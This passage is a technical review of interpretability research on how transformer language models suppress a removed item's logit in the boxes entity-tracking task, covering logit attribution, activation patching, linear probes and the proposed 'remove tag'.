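# How transformers avoid naming a removed item: proposed mechanisms for suppressing its logit, and their tests

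## The removal task and the ways a prediction score can fall

Entity tracking is the ability to keep up with where things are, and in what state, while a text describes changes to them. People do it when they follow a recipe. Language models, which produce text by predicting one small piece after another, need it for much the same kinds of text, and researchers often test it with short artificial stories about boxes. Here is one:

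> The peach is in Box 1, the clock and the jar are in Box 2, the brain is in Box 4. Remove the jar from Box 2. Box 2 contains the

The correct next word is "clock". The likely wrong answer is "jar", which appears twice in the prompt, the first time right beside "clock" and in the same box. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, has no step that deletes a word from its input. It computes a score for every word in its vocabulary, and to answer correctly it must give "jar" a lower score than "clock". How it does this is still an open problem, partly because one score can end up below another in several different ways.

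### The boxes dataset

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, built the dataset that this prompt imitates. Each scenario describes seven boxes, each holding up to three items from a set of 100 ordinary nouns (book, rock, brain), and then lists twelve operations. PUT brings a new item into a box, as in "Put the car into Box 1". REMOVE takes an item out of its box and out of the scenario. MOVE carries an item from one box to another, so it is a removal for the first box and a PUT for the second. A random procedure picks each operation from those possible at that point, so it never removes a jar from a box that has no jar. The model must complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains" for every box, at the start and again after each operation, which makes 91 questions per scenario.

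The boxes dataset avoids a fault that Kim and Schuster found in an earlier test, Alchemy, which used beakers of coloured liquid. A reader can tell a beaker's final state from an instruction to drain it, without reading anything else. Such cases, together with beakers that no instruction had changed, made up 87.6% of the questions. A classifier trained to predict the beakers' states from a model's internal activations was right on 86.8% of these easy cases and on 3.1% of the others. The boxes dataset therefore has no operation for emptying a box. A reader needs both the description of Box 2 and the instruction "Remove the jar from Box 2" to work out that a clock remains.

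The typical failure is to copy a box's initial contents whatever has happened to it since, as GPT-3 davinci and Flan-T5 mostly did in Kim and Schuster's tests. By contrast, GPT-3.5 text-davinci-003 still gave the correct contents of more than a quarter of the boxes after seven changes. Copying gives the correct answer when no operation touches the box, as *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) notes, so only questions about changed boxes test tracking.

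The boxes task uses an odd kind of text, so a mechanism that researchers find in it may not be the one a model uses when it processes a novel. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) criticises the task as abstract and reports that models do far better on naturalistic stories, at sizes well below what the boxes results had suggested was necessary.

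Mechanism studies also need tidier prompts than behavioural tests do. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reworded the descriptions from "Box 1 contains the apple" to "The apple is in Box 1". With the original wording, the final question repeats the opening words of a description, so a model could answer by copying what followed them earlier. Their questions end in "the", which rules out empty boxes, where the right answer would be "nothing". Each of the 100 item names is a single token in the models they studied, so each item has one score to follow.

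### From tokens to scores

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Layers never overwrite the stream, so to remove information that an earlier layer wrote, a later layer has to add the negative of it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of a transformer do this.

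A layer has two kinds of component. The first is the attention head, which moves information between positions. At position *i*, a head assigns a weight a(i, j) to each position *j* up to and including *i*; the weights are positive and sum to one. It also computes a value vector v(j) from the residual stream at each of those positions. The head then multiplies the weighted sum of the values, Σ a(i, j) v(j), by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position *i*. Elhage and colleagues stress that the weights, which determine where information comes from, are separable from the values, which determine what information is moved. Either can be used to keep the score of "jar" low. An inhibition head lowers the weight that later heads place on the word, so that they do not copy it. A negative head may place a large weight on the word but write a vector that lowers its score.

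Attention lets each position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. The first "jar" in the prompt is in the description, before the word "Remove", so its vector is the same whether or not a removal follows. Only vectors at or after the removal instruction can carry information about the removal.

The second kind of component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes its units as pattern detectors. When the incoming vector matches a unit's pattern, the unit adds its own vector to the stream, in proportion to the match. An MLP cannot bring in information from other positions, but it can compute something new from what the heads have brought.

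After the last layer, the network takes the dot product of the vector at the final position with a stored vector for each vocabulary token. Each dot product is that token's logit, and the matrix of stored vectors is called the unembedding. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one.

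Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too. Write o(c) for the output of component *c* at the last position and u(jar) for the unembedding vector of "jar". Apart from a rescaling step just before the unembedding,

logit(jar) = Σ o(c) · u(jar),

where the sum runs over the starting vector, every attention head and every MLP. Direct logit attribution reads off the separate terms. If the term for some head is −1.5, that head took 1.5 off the logit of "jar". *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) splits a head's term further by source token, which separates what the head contributed by attending to "jar" from what it contributed by attending elsewhere. The logit lens does something coarser: it applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the network stopped there, and shows which tokens lead at that depth. Newer lenses correct for the fact that middle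 layers do not quite share the format of the last one. *MicroLens* (2026) lists two: the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, and the Jacobian lens, which uses the average effect of a layer on the top of the network.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies direct logit attribution to a Sudoku-type task. Some heads specialise in a group of rows or columns. When a digit stands in a column, the responsible head lowers that digit's logit for all the other cells in the column. Averaging out one such head revealed a suppression gap of about 1.4 logits on its targets, against −0.2 on controls. The suppressed digits are ones that the rules exclude, not items that someone has removed.

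The method counts only a component's direct contribution to the output, so it can miss indirect effects. An inhibition head that makes later heads attend less to "jar" may score close to zero for "jar" itself and still be the reason the model answers "clock".

### Three ways to lose

Suppose that before the removal instruction "clock" and "jar" both have a logit of 12.0. After it "jar" stands at 12.1 and "clock" at 14.0. These numbers are invented, though Tang and colleagues did find that a removal phrase raises the logits of most items in the prompt. Leaving the rest of the vocabulary aside, the share of "jar" in the two was 50% at first. Now it is

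e^12.1 / (e^12.1 + e^14.0) = 1 / (1 + e^1.9) ≈ 13%.

"Jar" has lost most of its share while its logit went up. Only the difference between the two logits, 1.9, enters the result.

At least three mechanisms could produce exactly these numbers. In direct suppression, a component writes a vector that lowers the logit of "jar". In withheld support, components that would have raised that logit raise it less, and no component lowers it. In promotion of rivals, the logit of "jar" stays the same and something raises the logit of "clock". For each mechanism, the table gives one set of contributions and the logits that would result from setting the responsible head's output to zero.

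| Mechanism | Change after the removal instruction | Logits with the responsible head at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Direct suppression | Every item name gains 2.0; one head writes −1.9 against "jar" | "jar" 14.0, "clock" 14.0 |
| Withheld support | Every item name gains 2.0; a copying head that gave both items 3.0 now gives "jar" only 1.1 | "jar" 11.0, "clock" 11.0 |
| Promotion of rivals | Every item name gains 0.1; one head adds a further 1.9 to "clock" | "jar" 12.1, "clock" 12.1 |

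In every row, zeroing the head makes the two items' logits equal again. A researcher who recorded only the difference between the logits would get the same result in all three cases and could apply any of the three labels to it. The separate logits distinguish the cases. In the first, "jar" recovers; in the second, both items drop; and in the third, only "clock" drops. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) favors the logit difference over any other single measure, but recommends checking the individual logits too, because a change in either one can change the difference.

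Even individual logits need care, because they have no natural zero. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, adding 1 to every logit in the vocabulary does not change the output. A claim that "jar" rose by 0.1 therefore depends on the reference point. If "jar" and "clock" were the only words in the vocabulary, lowering one by 1.9 would have the same effect as raising the other by 1.9. Other words make it possible to distinguish the two changes. "Brain", which sits in Box 4 throughout, gains 2.0 under direct suppression, as "clock" does, so the gap between "clock" and "brain" stays the same. Under promotion of rivals, that gap widens by 1.9. Researchers can also fix the zero by convention, subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary from every logit.

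Comparison with "brain" cannot distinguish direct suppression from withheld support, because "jar" alone falls behind in both cases. Telling them apart requires checking inside the model whether any component contributes negatively to the score for "jar" or whether a positive contribution has only shrunk. Identifying a shrunken contribution also requires a comparison, usually with the same prompt without the removal instruction.

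Probability and rank are more familiar measures, but both can mislead here. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Rank is a token's position when all tokens are sorted from highest logit to lowest, so a larger number means a less likely token. A change in a token's logit doesn't affect its rank unless the token passes a neighbour. Rank can also rise steeply for a token whose own logit has hardly changed, if enough others overtake it.

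### Tools for reading and altering a model

Direct logit attribution analyzes the network without changing its computation. Most of the evidence on suppression comes from a few other methods, all but one of which intervene on the computation.

The exception is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on recorded activations. It might take the residual stream at the second "jar", compute one weighted sum of its numbers for "present" and another for "removed", and output the label with the larger sum. A probe that does well on new prompts shows that the activations contain this information in an accessible form, but the model itself may not use it.

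Null-space projection uses a probe to intervene on the model. It deletes from an activation the directions that the probe uses, so the probe's weighted sums are all zero and it can no longer distinguish "removed" from "present". The model then continues running with the rest of the activation unchanged. If it now gives "jar" as an answer, the deleted directions mattered to the behaviour. But they may have carried information other than the removal, so a careful experiment also checks that the model still names the items it should.

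Ablation replaces a component's whole output with something neutral. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that replacing the output with zero gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on its usual average. They instead used the component's average output over a set of other prompts. This removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of prompts determines what the ablation removes.

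Activation patching is more selective. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it in terms of two prompts and three runs. For example, the source prompt could contain "Remove the jar from Box 2" and the target prompt "Remove the clock from Box 2", with everything else the same. The researcher runs the source prompt and saves its activations, then runs the target prompt, whose answer is "jar". The third run repeats the target prompt but replaces one activation, such as the residual stream at the item name in the instruction, with the one saved from the source run. If the answer changes from "jar" to "clock", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two removals.

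Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish copying a working activation into a failing run, which tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, from copying a disrupted activation into a working run, which tests whether the original activation is necessary. Suppose that either of two heads can suppress "jar" alone. Disrupting one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who tried only that would wrongly rule out both, but restoring either one to a failing run brings the behaviour back. If the two heads must instead work in sequence, disrupting either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only the earlier one may have no effect.

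Ordinary patching lets the changed activation affect everything downstream. Path patching confines the change to the route between a chosen sender and a chosen receiver, while other routes keep their original values. Researchers can use it to test whether a head lowers the logit of "jar" by writing directly to the output or by altering a later head's attention, which are rival accounts of suppression. Attention knockout is a cruder method that forces the attention weight from one position to another to zero, for instance from the final "the" to the second "jar", in some or all layers. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) traces the method to studies by Wang and colleagues and by Geva and colleagues. If the researcher blocks the link before the softmax that produces the weights, the remaining weights grow, so the knockout also strengthens the influence of other positions.

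### A neighbouring task: indirect object identification

Much of what researchers know about suppression in transformers comes from a different task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". Wang and colleagues chose the task because a simple procedure solves it: list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and give the other. They studied GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, and was higher 99.3% of the time. The right name's mean probability was only 49%, since much of the rest went to words other than the two names. IOI remains a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*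 (2026) used it to study why GPT-2 small fails on some prompts, and measured an accuracy of 79.7%.

IOI resembles removal in that the text contains two words the model could plausibly copy, only one of which is correct. In both tasks, the wrong answer, like "jar", occurs twice and the right answer, like "clock", occurs once.

The two tasks are only partly alike, though. Repetition is the whole cue in IOI, where no one has taken John away, but it cannot be the whole cue in the boxes task. After "Move the peach from Box 1 to Box 2", the word "peach" has also occurred twice, and it is a correct answer for Box 2. A model that penalised every repeated item would handle simple removals well and fail on moves. The head in GPT-2 small that suppresses "John" therefore shows that a transformer can suppress a name in its context, but only an experiment on removal can show whether the same kind of head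 responds to the word "Remove".

### Where the record sits and what it does

Accounts of how a transformer avoids saying "jar" address two easily confused questions. The first is where the network records that the jar is gone. The record can't be at the first mention of "jar", because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and the removal instruction comes later. It could be at the item's name in the removal instruction, the box number that follows, the full stop at the end, or some later position. There may also be no record before the question arrives, in which case attention heads at the last token work out the answer directly from the words of the instruction.

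The other question is how this information, wherever it is stored, changes the final score. The model may lower the removed item's score directly, raise it less than it otherwise would, raise the scores of rival items, or do some combination of these. The effect may come from one head or from many components at once.

Knowing where a model records that an item was removed leaves largely open how that record affects the output, and vice versa. Suppose the record is a mark on the second "jar". A head at the last token could attend to the marked word and lower its logit. The mark could instead keep copying heads from attending to the word, or feed an MLP that raises the logits of whatever else is in the box. If erasing the mark makes the model predict "jar" again, the experiment has located the record but hasn't shown which of these routes it takes to the output. Finding a head that strongly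 lowers the logit of "jar" reveals part of the route, but the head's information could still come from any position from the removal instruction onward.

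## What happens to a removed item's logit and rank

Tang and colleagues compared models' logits on pairs of prompts that differ in one sentence, the removal instruction, and found that a removed item's logit hardly changes on average. Any account of removal has to explain how a model can leave an item out of its answer when the item's logit stays about the same.

### The prompt pairs

There were two kinds of pair. The table shows them with two of the seven boxes and with the item names used above.

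| Removal from | Prompt without the instruction | Prompt with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The queried box | The jar and the clock are in Box 2, the brain is in Box 4. Box 2 contains the | The jar and the clock are in Box 2, the brain is in Box 4. Remove the jar from Box 2. Box 2 contains the |
| An irrelevant box | The brain is in Box 2, the jar and the clock are in Box 4. Box 2 contains the | The brain is in Box 2, the jar and the clock are in Box 4. Remove the jar from Box 4. Box 2 contains the |

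Tang and colleagues measured the logit and rank of "jar" at the final "the" in both prompts and subtracted the left-hand values from the right-hand ones. They did the same for the items that stayed in place. In the second kind of pair, the two boxes' contents are swapped, so the item and the question are the same but the item is removed from a box that the question doesn't mention. The main analysis used 500 examples of each kind.

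When the instruction removed an item from the queried box, that box started with two items, so one correct answer always remained. The instruction always removed the item listed first. Models tend to list a box's contents in the order the text gave them, so without the instruction the first word is likely to be "jar", and the instruction makes a different answer correct. The main plots include only prompts where the model's top-scoring token was correct.

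That last restriction guarantees part of the result. For the answer to be correct after a removal from the queried box, "clock" has to outscore "jar". If "jar" ranked first without the instruction, it must drop at least one place when the instruction is added. When the removal is from the irrelevant box, the correct answer is "brain", which can rank first whether or not "jar" moves relative to the other items. A loss of rank after an irrelevant removal is therefore more informative.

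### Other items rise and the removed item stays put

The main results come from CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model with extra training on code, tested zero-shot (with no worked examples in the prompt). Adding the removal instruction raised the logits of most items in the prompt, including some of the removed ones, but the logits of removed items rose significantly less than those of the others. The logits of items removed from the queried box rose least, with an average change close to zero.

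The suppression is therefore relative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "jar" has a logit of 14.0, "clock" 13.5 and "brain" 12.5, and that the instruction adds 2.0 to every item except "jar". "Jar" still has 14.0 but drops from first to third, behind "clock" at 15.5 and "brain" at 14.5. Tang and colleagues found a loss of rank after both kinds of removal, though it was smaller when the removal was from an irrelevant box.

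Surprisingly, a sentence about the jar raises the score of "brain". Tang and colleagues suggest that the model gives more weight to most of the item names in the context. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related effect in factual questions, which it calls contextual entrainment. When a distracting sentence or a single random word came before a question, its tokens had higher logits, whether or not they were relevant to the question. For example, putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes made "Promotion" a more likely answer. The probabilities of such tokens, typically between 0.00001 and 0.001, could grow by a factor of 10 to 100.

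Entrainment helps explain why item names score well in a boxes prompt. It doesn't directly explain the further rise of "brain", which occurs once in both prompts of a pair. It matters more for "jar", which the removal instruction mentions a second time. If a second mention also raises a token's logit, the flat average for "jar" combines that rise with a drop of about the same size, and the suppression is stronger than it looks. This is an extrapolation, because Niu and colleagues compared prompts with and without a token, not prompts with one mention and two.

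A flat total is also compatible with direct suppression, withheld support and promotion of rivals. Tang and colleagues describe the suppression as indirect. Their measurement is consistent with this, but it would look the same if a negative head happened to offset a general rise in the logits of the item names.

The difference between the two kinds of removal is no easier to interpret. Before the instruction, "jar" is a correct answer only in the first kind of pair. There, the heads that fetch the contents of the queried box presumably raise its logit, so it can fall further. The instruction also repeats the number of the queried box only in the first kind of pair. Either fact could make the drop larger there, even if no mechanism ties the removal to a particular box.

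### Other models and prompts

Tang and colleagues repeated the rank measurement on models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. In most of them, items removed from the queried box again lost the most rank, items removed from an irrelevant box lost less, and the remaining items did best. Most of the differences were statistically significant. The replication reports ranks, so the evidence for a near-zero change in the logit itself comes mainly from CodeLlama-13B.

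In the zero-shot setting, the removal instruction moved the unaffected items up the ranking in most models. With two worked examples in the prompt, this gain nearly disappeared, and in some models it became a small loss, but the removed items still did worse than the rest. Tang and colleagues plausibly suggest that, without examples, the instruction helps the model infer that the answer should be one of the items, which two examples already make clear.

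Rank can't show whether the general rise in logits has disappeared, though, because once the item names occupy the top places, a further rise in all their logits would leave the ranking unchanged. The two-shot result does show that a removed item can fall behind the others even when they are not visibly rising.

The loss of rank after irrelevant removals might have been a by-product of extra training on code, which improves accuracy on the boxes task. In programs, deleting a variable usually deletes it everywhere. Tang and colleagues therefore looked at three models that they class as not pretrained on code. In Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, but not in Llama-2-7B, items removed from an irrelevant box ranked significantly lower than items that stayed put.

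That exception may be weak evidence about code. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* compared models with a baseline that guesses up to three items from those mentioned together with the box. Once an operation had affected the box, neither Llama-2-7B nor its code-trained counterpart did better than this baseline. A model that makes so little use of removal instructions would show little suppression. The two experiments used different prompts, so this explanation is a guess.

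Model size also complicates comparisons in another way. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended the work on entrainment from single tokens to whole sentences and tested 26 models. A sentence in the prompt became a more likely continuation even when it was false, but the effect was weaker in larger models. If the same holds for item names, mentioning an item raises its logit less in a large model, so there is less to suppress, and equal losses of rank in a small and a large model would not imply equal suppression.

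### Distance from the queried box

In about 10,000 zero-shot prompts for CodeLlama-13B, items removed from an irrelevant box fell further in rank when that box was close to the queried box in the description. The pattern was weaker when the queried box was in the middle of the list.

Tang and colleagues looked for this pattern because of earlier work on binding, the process by which a model links an item to its box or owner. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists of up to 20 linked groups, such as people and the foods they love, with no changes of state. They replaced the vector at the last token with one from a prompt that asked about a different position in the list, and the answers clustered around that position. This positional signal determined the answer at either end of the list, but in the middle it was diffuse and accounted for only about 20%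 of the model's behaviour.

The resemblance led Tang and colleagues to suggest that removal, as a kind of unbinding, also uses position. Their data support a weaker conclusion, because items that were not removed showed the same dependence on distance. A positional signal that spills over to neighbouring boxes would give their items higher initial logits, which could then fall further when the prompt changes in any way. The pattern also depends on the setting. With two worked examples, it largely vanished for irrelevant removals in CodeLlama-13B but remained in Gemma-2-9B.

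### A second mention without a removal

When Tang and colleagues added a PUT instruction, a sentence that puts a new item into a box, the item's logit rose whether the sentence named the queried box or another one, though it rose more for the queried box. The item's rank improved by about the same amount in either case. Two-shot prompts and Gemma-2-2B gave similar results. So a sentence about one box changes an item's score even when the question is about another, whether the sentence adds the item or removes it.

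However, PUT and REMOVE start from different baselines. A removed item has already been mentioned in the description, while a new item is usually absent from the prompt until the PUT sentence introduces it. The comparison for PUT therefore largely measures the effect of a first mention. Accordingly, the plots allow for rank changes of up to 1,000 places for PUT but cut off at 20 for REMOVE.

The REMOVE pairs don't include a prompt that mentions the jar again but leaves it where it is, such as "Look at the jar in Box 2." Adding the removal instruction makes the prompt longer, repeats an item name and a box number, and introduces the verb "remove". As Heimersheim and Nanda point out for patching, a pair of prompts can reveal only what depends on the differences between them, so the REMOVE pairs can't separate the effects of these changes. Comparing "Remove the jar" with "Look at the jar" would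 separate the effect of removal from that of repetition. Comparing "Remove the jar" with "Remove the clock" would hold length and verb constant and change only which item is removed.

Such a control can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested how well a probe could recover a concept from the model's internal activations after prompts that plainly mention the concept, prompts that call for its suppression, and prompts without it. Recovery was best after plain mention, somewhat worse after suppression, and far worse when the concept was absent. A suppression prompt therefore seems to strengthen the concept if the only baseline is absence, but weakens it relative to plain mention. The experiment measured internal representations, not output logits, so it cannot supply the missing figure for the boxes task.

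### Suppression and correct answers

Tang and colleagues found that the removed item's logit in CodeLlama-13B changed by about the same amount whether the model's first token was correct or incorrect. The item's loss of rank was, if anything, slightly smaller in the correct cases, and the other models showed no consistent pattern. If suppressing the removed item is what makes an answer correct, suppression should be weaker in the incorrect cases, so they conclude that failures probably have some cause other than a breakdown of suppression.

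The finding doesn't fit well with a simple account in which the model answers correctly when suppression succeeds and incorrectly when it fails. If the model had answered "jar" after the jar was removed from Box 2, "jar" would still rank first and could have lost no rank. Errors of this kind would make the loss of rank smaller in incorrect cases than in correct ones. The loss isn't smaller, so many of the wrong first tokens are probably other words, such as an item from a neighbouring box.

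On prompts with a single removal, CodeLlama-13B's top-scoring first token was correct 84% of the time, but its full answer, the exact set of items left in the box, was correct only 32% of the time. Recall, the share of the correct items that the model named, was 0.83, while precision, the share of the named items that were correct, was 0.54. The model usually named the items in the box but also added wrong ones. Sometimes it gave the box's original contents, including the removed item, and sometimes it added items from adjacent boxes.

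Larger models and better prompts reduce the problem. On longer scenarios with mixed operations, when one operation had affected the queried box, Llama-3.1-70B gave the full correct answer in 28.8% of cases zero-shot and 91.3% with two worked examples. CodeLlama-13B reached 12.6% zero-shot, even without the empty boxes. Tang and colleagues chose CodeLlama-13B for the detailed work because it takes less compute to run and handles single operations well, at least for the first token.

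A model's scores and written answers also differ outside the boxes task. In the short stories used in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, the base version of OLMo 2 1B gave the higher probability to an object's true location 88.5% of the time. But base models did no better than chance when they had to write the location, probably because they lacked training in answering questions. Instruction tuning greatly improved the written answers of larger models in the family.

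On about half of all the prompts (84% minus 32%), CodeLlama-13B got the first item right but a later part of the answer wrong. After "clock", the model can stop or continue with "and the", which makes "jar" a candidate again. The logit and rank measurements stop at the first "the", so they don't show whether "jar" is still behind later in the answer, where many of the errors occur.

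## The view that a mark on the item's name records the removal

The logits at the final "the" show that "jar" falls behind the other items, but they don't show which part of the prompt causes this. Tang and colleagues propose that when a model processes "Remove the jar from Box 2", it adds a signal to the residual stream at the word "jar" in that instruction. They call this signal a remove tag, and they propose that later components use it to keep "jar" out of the answer when the question arrives.

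The case for this view includes evidence that the model has no up-to-date list of the boxes' contents to answer from. In addition, a probe can detect the mark on the name of the removed item, a jar, and deleting the mark makes the model name the jar again.

### No running record of the boxes

A model that updated its record of all seven boxes after every sentence would not need tags. After the removal, the entry for Box 2 would contain only the clock, and the model could answer from that entry. Tang and colleagues looked for such a record with linear probes at the final "the", training a separate set for each layer.

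They trained 100 global probes, one per item, to predict which of the seven boxes holds the item or that it is "not present". They also trained 100 local probes, which predict only whether an item is in the queried box, and 100 mention probes, which predict whether it occurs anywhere in the text. Most of the 100 items don't occur in a given prompt, so a global probe that always predicted "not present" would score well overall. Accuracy on the items that the prompt mentions is therefore more useful.

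On those items, the global probes for CodeLlama-13B stayed below 0.3 at every layer, against a chance level of about 0.12. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, and the mention probes also did well. The final vector therefore contains information about which items the text mentions and which are in the queried box, but a linear probe can extract little about the other six boxes. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

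The figure of 0.9 overstates how well the local probes work, though. Most mentioned items are in some other box, so a probe that always answered "not in the queried box" would be right about six times out of seven, or 0.86. Recall and precision are more informative. The local probes found 63% of the items in the queried box, and 57% of the items they placed in that box were actually there.

That is far from perfect, but much better than the results from positions inside the operations. If the model kept a running record, it would probably update the entry for a box at the box number in each instruction, where it has just processed the whole change. Probes at those positions, trained on the last layer only, found 29% of the items in the box, with a precision of 13%. In Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 51% and 15%. The model seems to compute the contents of a box only after the question has named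 it.

A poor probe score doesn't prove that information is absent, because the model could store it in a form that a linear probe can't extract. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion by patching. Their prompts put one item in each of three boxes and then swapped the contents of two boxes. They patched in activations from a different prompt, either at the full stop after the swap instruction or at the colon just before the answer. If the model had rewritten the contents of every box by the full stop, a patch there should have changed the answers about all three. It affected only the answer about the box in the original question, while the patch at the colon had a stronger effect on all three. The model took the answer directly from the item's original mention. On this account, a swap changes where the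 model retrieves the item from, and the change happens when the question arrives.

The model might still work through the operations in order at the last token, handling later operations in later layers. In that case, probes for the earlier contents of Box 2, the jar and the clock, should peak in earlier layers than probes for the final contents. Tang and colleagues found no such order in either CodeLlama-13B or Llama-3.1-70B.

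Li et al. (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that language models can learn efficient state-tracking mechanisms, so this is not a limit on what transformers can do. Their models combined a series of permutations across layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that the boxes task gives a model less reason to combine operations across layers. The answer is already a word in the prompt, and each operation names the item it affects, so a model can collect the relevant pieces at the end.

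### Detecting the tag

Without a running record, the information about the removal has to come from the instruction itself. To find out where, Tang and colleagues trained 700 linear classifiers, which they call ternary probes, one for each pairing of the 100 items with the seven boxes. Each probe has three possible outputs: the item does not exist in that box, it exists there, or an operation has removed it.

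Each probe takes as input the residual stream at one layer and one position. One set of probes uses the positions of item names and another uses those of box numbers, in every description and operation. At either position in "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probe for the jar and Box 2 should output "removed", while the probe for the brain and Box 5 should output "does not exist". Since "does not exist" is the right output for nearly all of the 700 pairs, the accuracy that matters is on the one pair that the phrase is about.

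This accuracy was high at both positions, especially around layers 5 to 10, and higher at the box number than at the item name. In Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy was also highest in the early layers, peaking at about 0.84 at the item name.

This peak is about as high as it could be. A third of the operations are moves, such as "Move the apple in Box 1 to Box 3". The apple is then "removed" with respect to Box 1 and "exists" with respect to Box 3, but neither box number has appeared when the model processes "apple". A probe at that position can therefore do no better than chance on moves, which caps its overall accuracy at 1 − 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.83. When Tang's group left out the moves, the probe at the item name in CodeLlama-13B was almost perfect.

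Accuracy at the box number also fell steadily for operations that came later in the text, while accuracy at the item name held up. The tags that later operations leave at their box numbers are harder to detect from the start. They don't fade with age, since later text can't alter a tag.

The model also does not combine the tags into a running record as it reads. After "Remove the apple from Box 1. Remove the banana from Box 2", such a record at the final "2" would include the removal of both the apple and the banana. Tang and colleagues trained another set of probes to find these records, but the probes' accuracy on all the pairs mentioned so far was close to the chance level of one in three. Each instruction seems to have only its own tag, so whatever uses the tags has to read them from each instruction separately.

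The near-perfect score at the item name is less impressive than it sounds, because without moves the verb alone determines the right output. An item that follows "Remove" is removed, and an item in the description or after "Put" exists. The probe could succeed by detecting a trace of the word "Remove", which comes two words before "jar". The remove tag may be nothing more than this trace. The trace would still count as a remove tag if the model used it to avoid saying "jar", but a probe can't show whether the model does so.

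### Deleting the tag

To test whether the model uses the tag, Tang and colleagues took 100 single-removal prompts that the model had answered correctly. They applied null-space projection to the vector at "jar" in the instruction, one layer at a time, and let the model write its answer.

They counted how often the model named the removed item and how often it still named the other items that the description had put in the queried box. In the running example, the model should go from naming only the clock to naming both the clock and the jar.

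Deleting the tag at "jar" met both criteria in the early layers. Deleting it at the "2" did not make the model name the jar, which surprised Tang's group, since the probe had been more accurate there. They tried stronger interventions at the box number. They deleted the tag in every layer up to a chosen one, and in every layer from a chosen one onward. They also pushed the vector across the probe's boundary, so that the probe no longer classified it as "removed", and strengthened the "exists" signal. None of these made the model name the jar.

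The effect at the item name also held in prompts with up to twelve operations. Deleting the tag at layer three, where the single-operation tests had worked best, worked about equally well wherever the removal appeared in the text. The two positions differed in the same way in Llama-3.1-70B.

This is the best evidence for the remove tag. The failure at the box number strengthens it by showing that not every disturbance to the instruction brings the jar back, so something at the word "jar" matters in particular.

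Neither criterion penalises extra items. If the intervention made a model list every item in the text, the answer would include both the jar and the clock and count as a full success. CodeLlama-13B often adds items from neighbouring boxes even without an intervention, so it would help to know how many wrong items the restored answers contained.

### Items that arrive and items that move

The same method gave a different result for PUT. After "Put the watch into Box 1", where the box already holds a peach, deleting the "exists" signal should make the model drop the watch and keep the peach. This worked in a few early layers at the box number, and less well at the item name. At the item name, the model tended to drop the peach too, and in about 80% of these errors it named an item one position away from the right one. It usually named as many items as before, so Tang and colleagues suggest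 that the model tracks the number of items in a box separately from their identity.

The box number matters for PUT because it is part of the route by which the model finds the watch. Using path patching, Tang's group traced this route through four groups of attention heads in CodeLlama-13B:

- At the "1" in "Put the watch into Box 1", heads in early layers gather information about where the watch stands in the list of items.
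- At the "1" in the question, heads in the middle layers attend to the earlier "1" and pick up this positional information.
- At the final "the", other middle-layer heads collect it from the question's box number.
- Heads in later layers, also at the final "the", use it to attend to "watch" and raise its logit.

The model uses a similar circuit for items in the initial description. The two circuits share many of the heads at the final "the" but few of the earlier ones, and they carry positional information in much the same directions of the residual stream.

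The account of PUT runs from the instruction to the logit, but it can't simply be reused for removal, because it ends in heads that raise the logit of the item they find. The one hint of suppression in this part of the work came from Gemma-2-2B, where the circuit for described items did better alone than the whole model did. This suggests that heads outside the circuit lower those items' logits, but the prompts in that experiment only added an item and removed none.

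MOVE combines the two patterns. After "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", a question about Box 0 gives the same result as a removal. Deleting the tag at "apple" brings the apple back as an answer, but deleting it at the box number doesn't. A question about Box 1 gives the same result as PUT, and the box number matters most. One sentence can therefore leave both a remove tag on the item's name and an "exists" signal at its new box. When the question is about Box 1, the "exists" signal presumably has to outweigh the tag.

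### Information that the model holds but may not use

So a probe at the box number could detect the removal very accurately, but deleting what the probe relied on had no effect on the answer.

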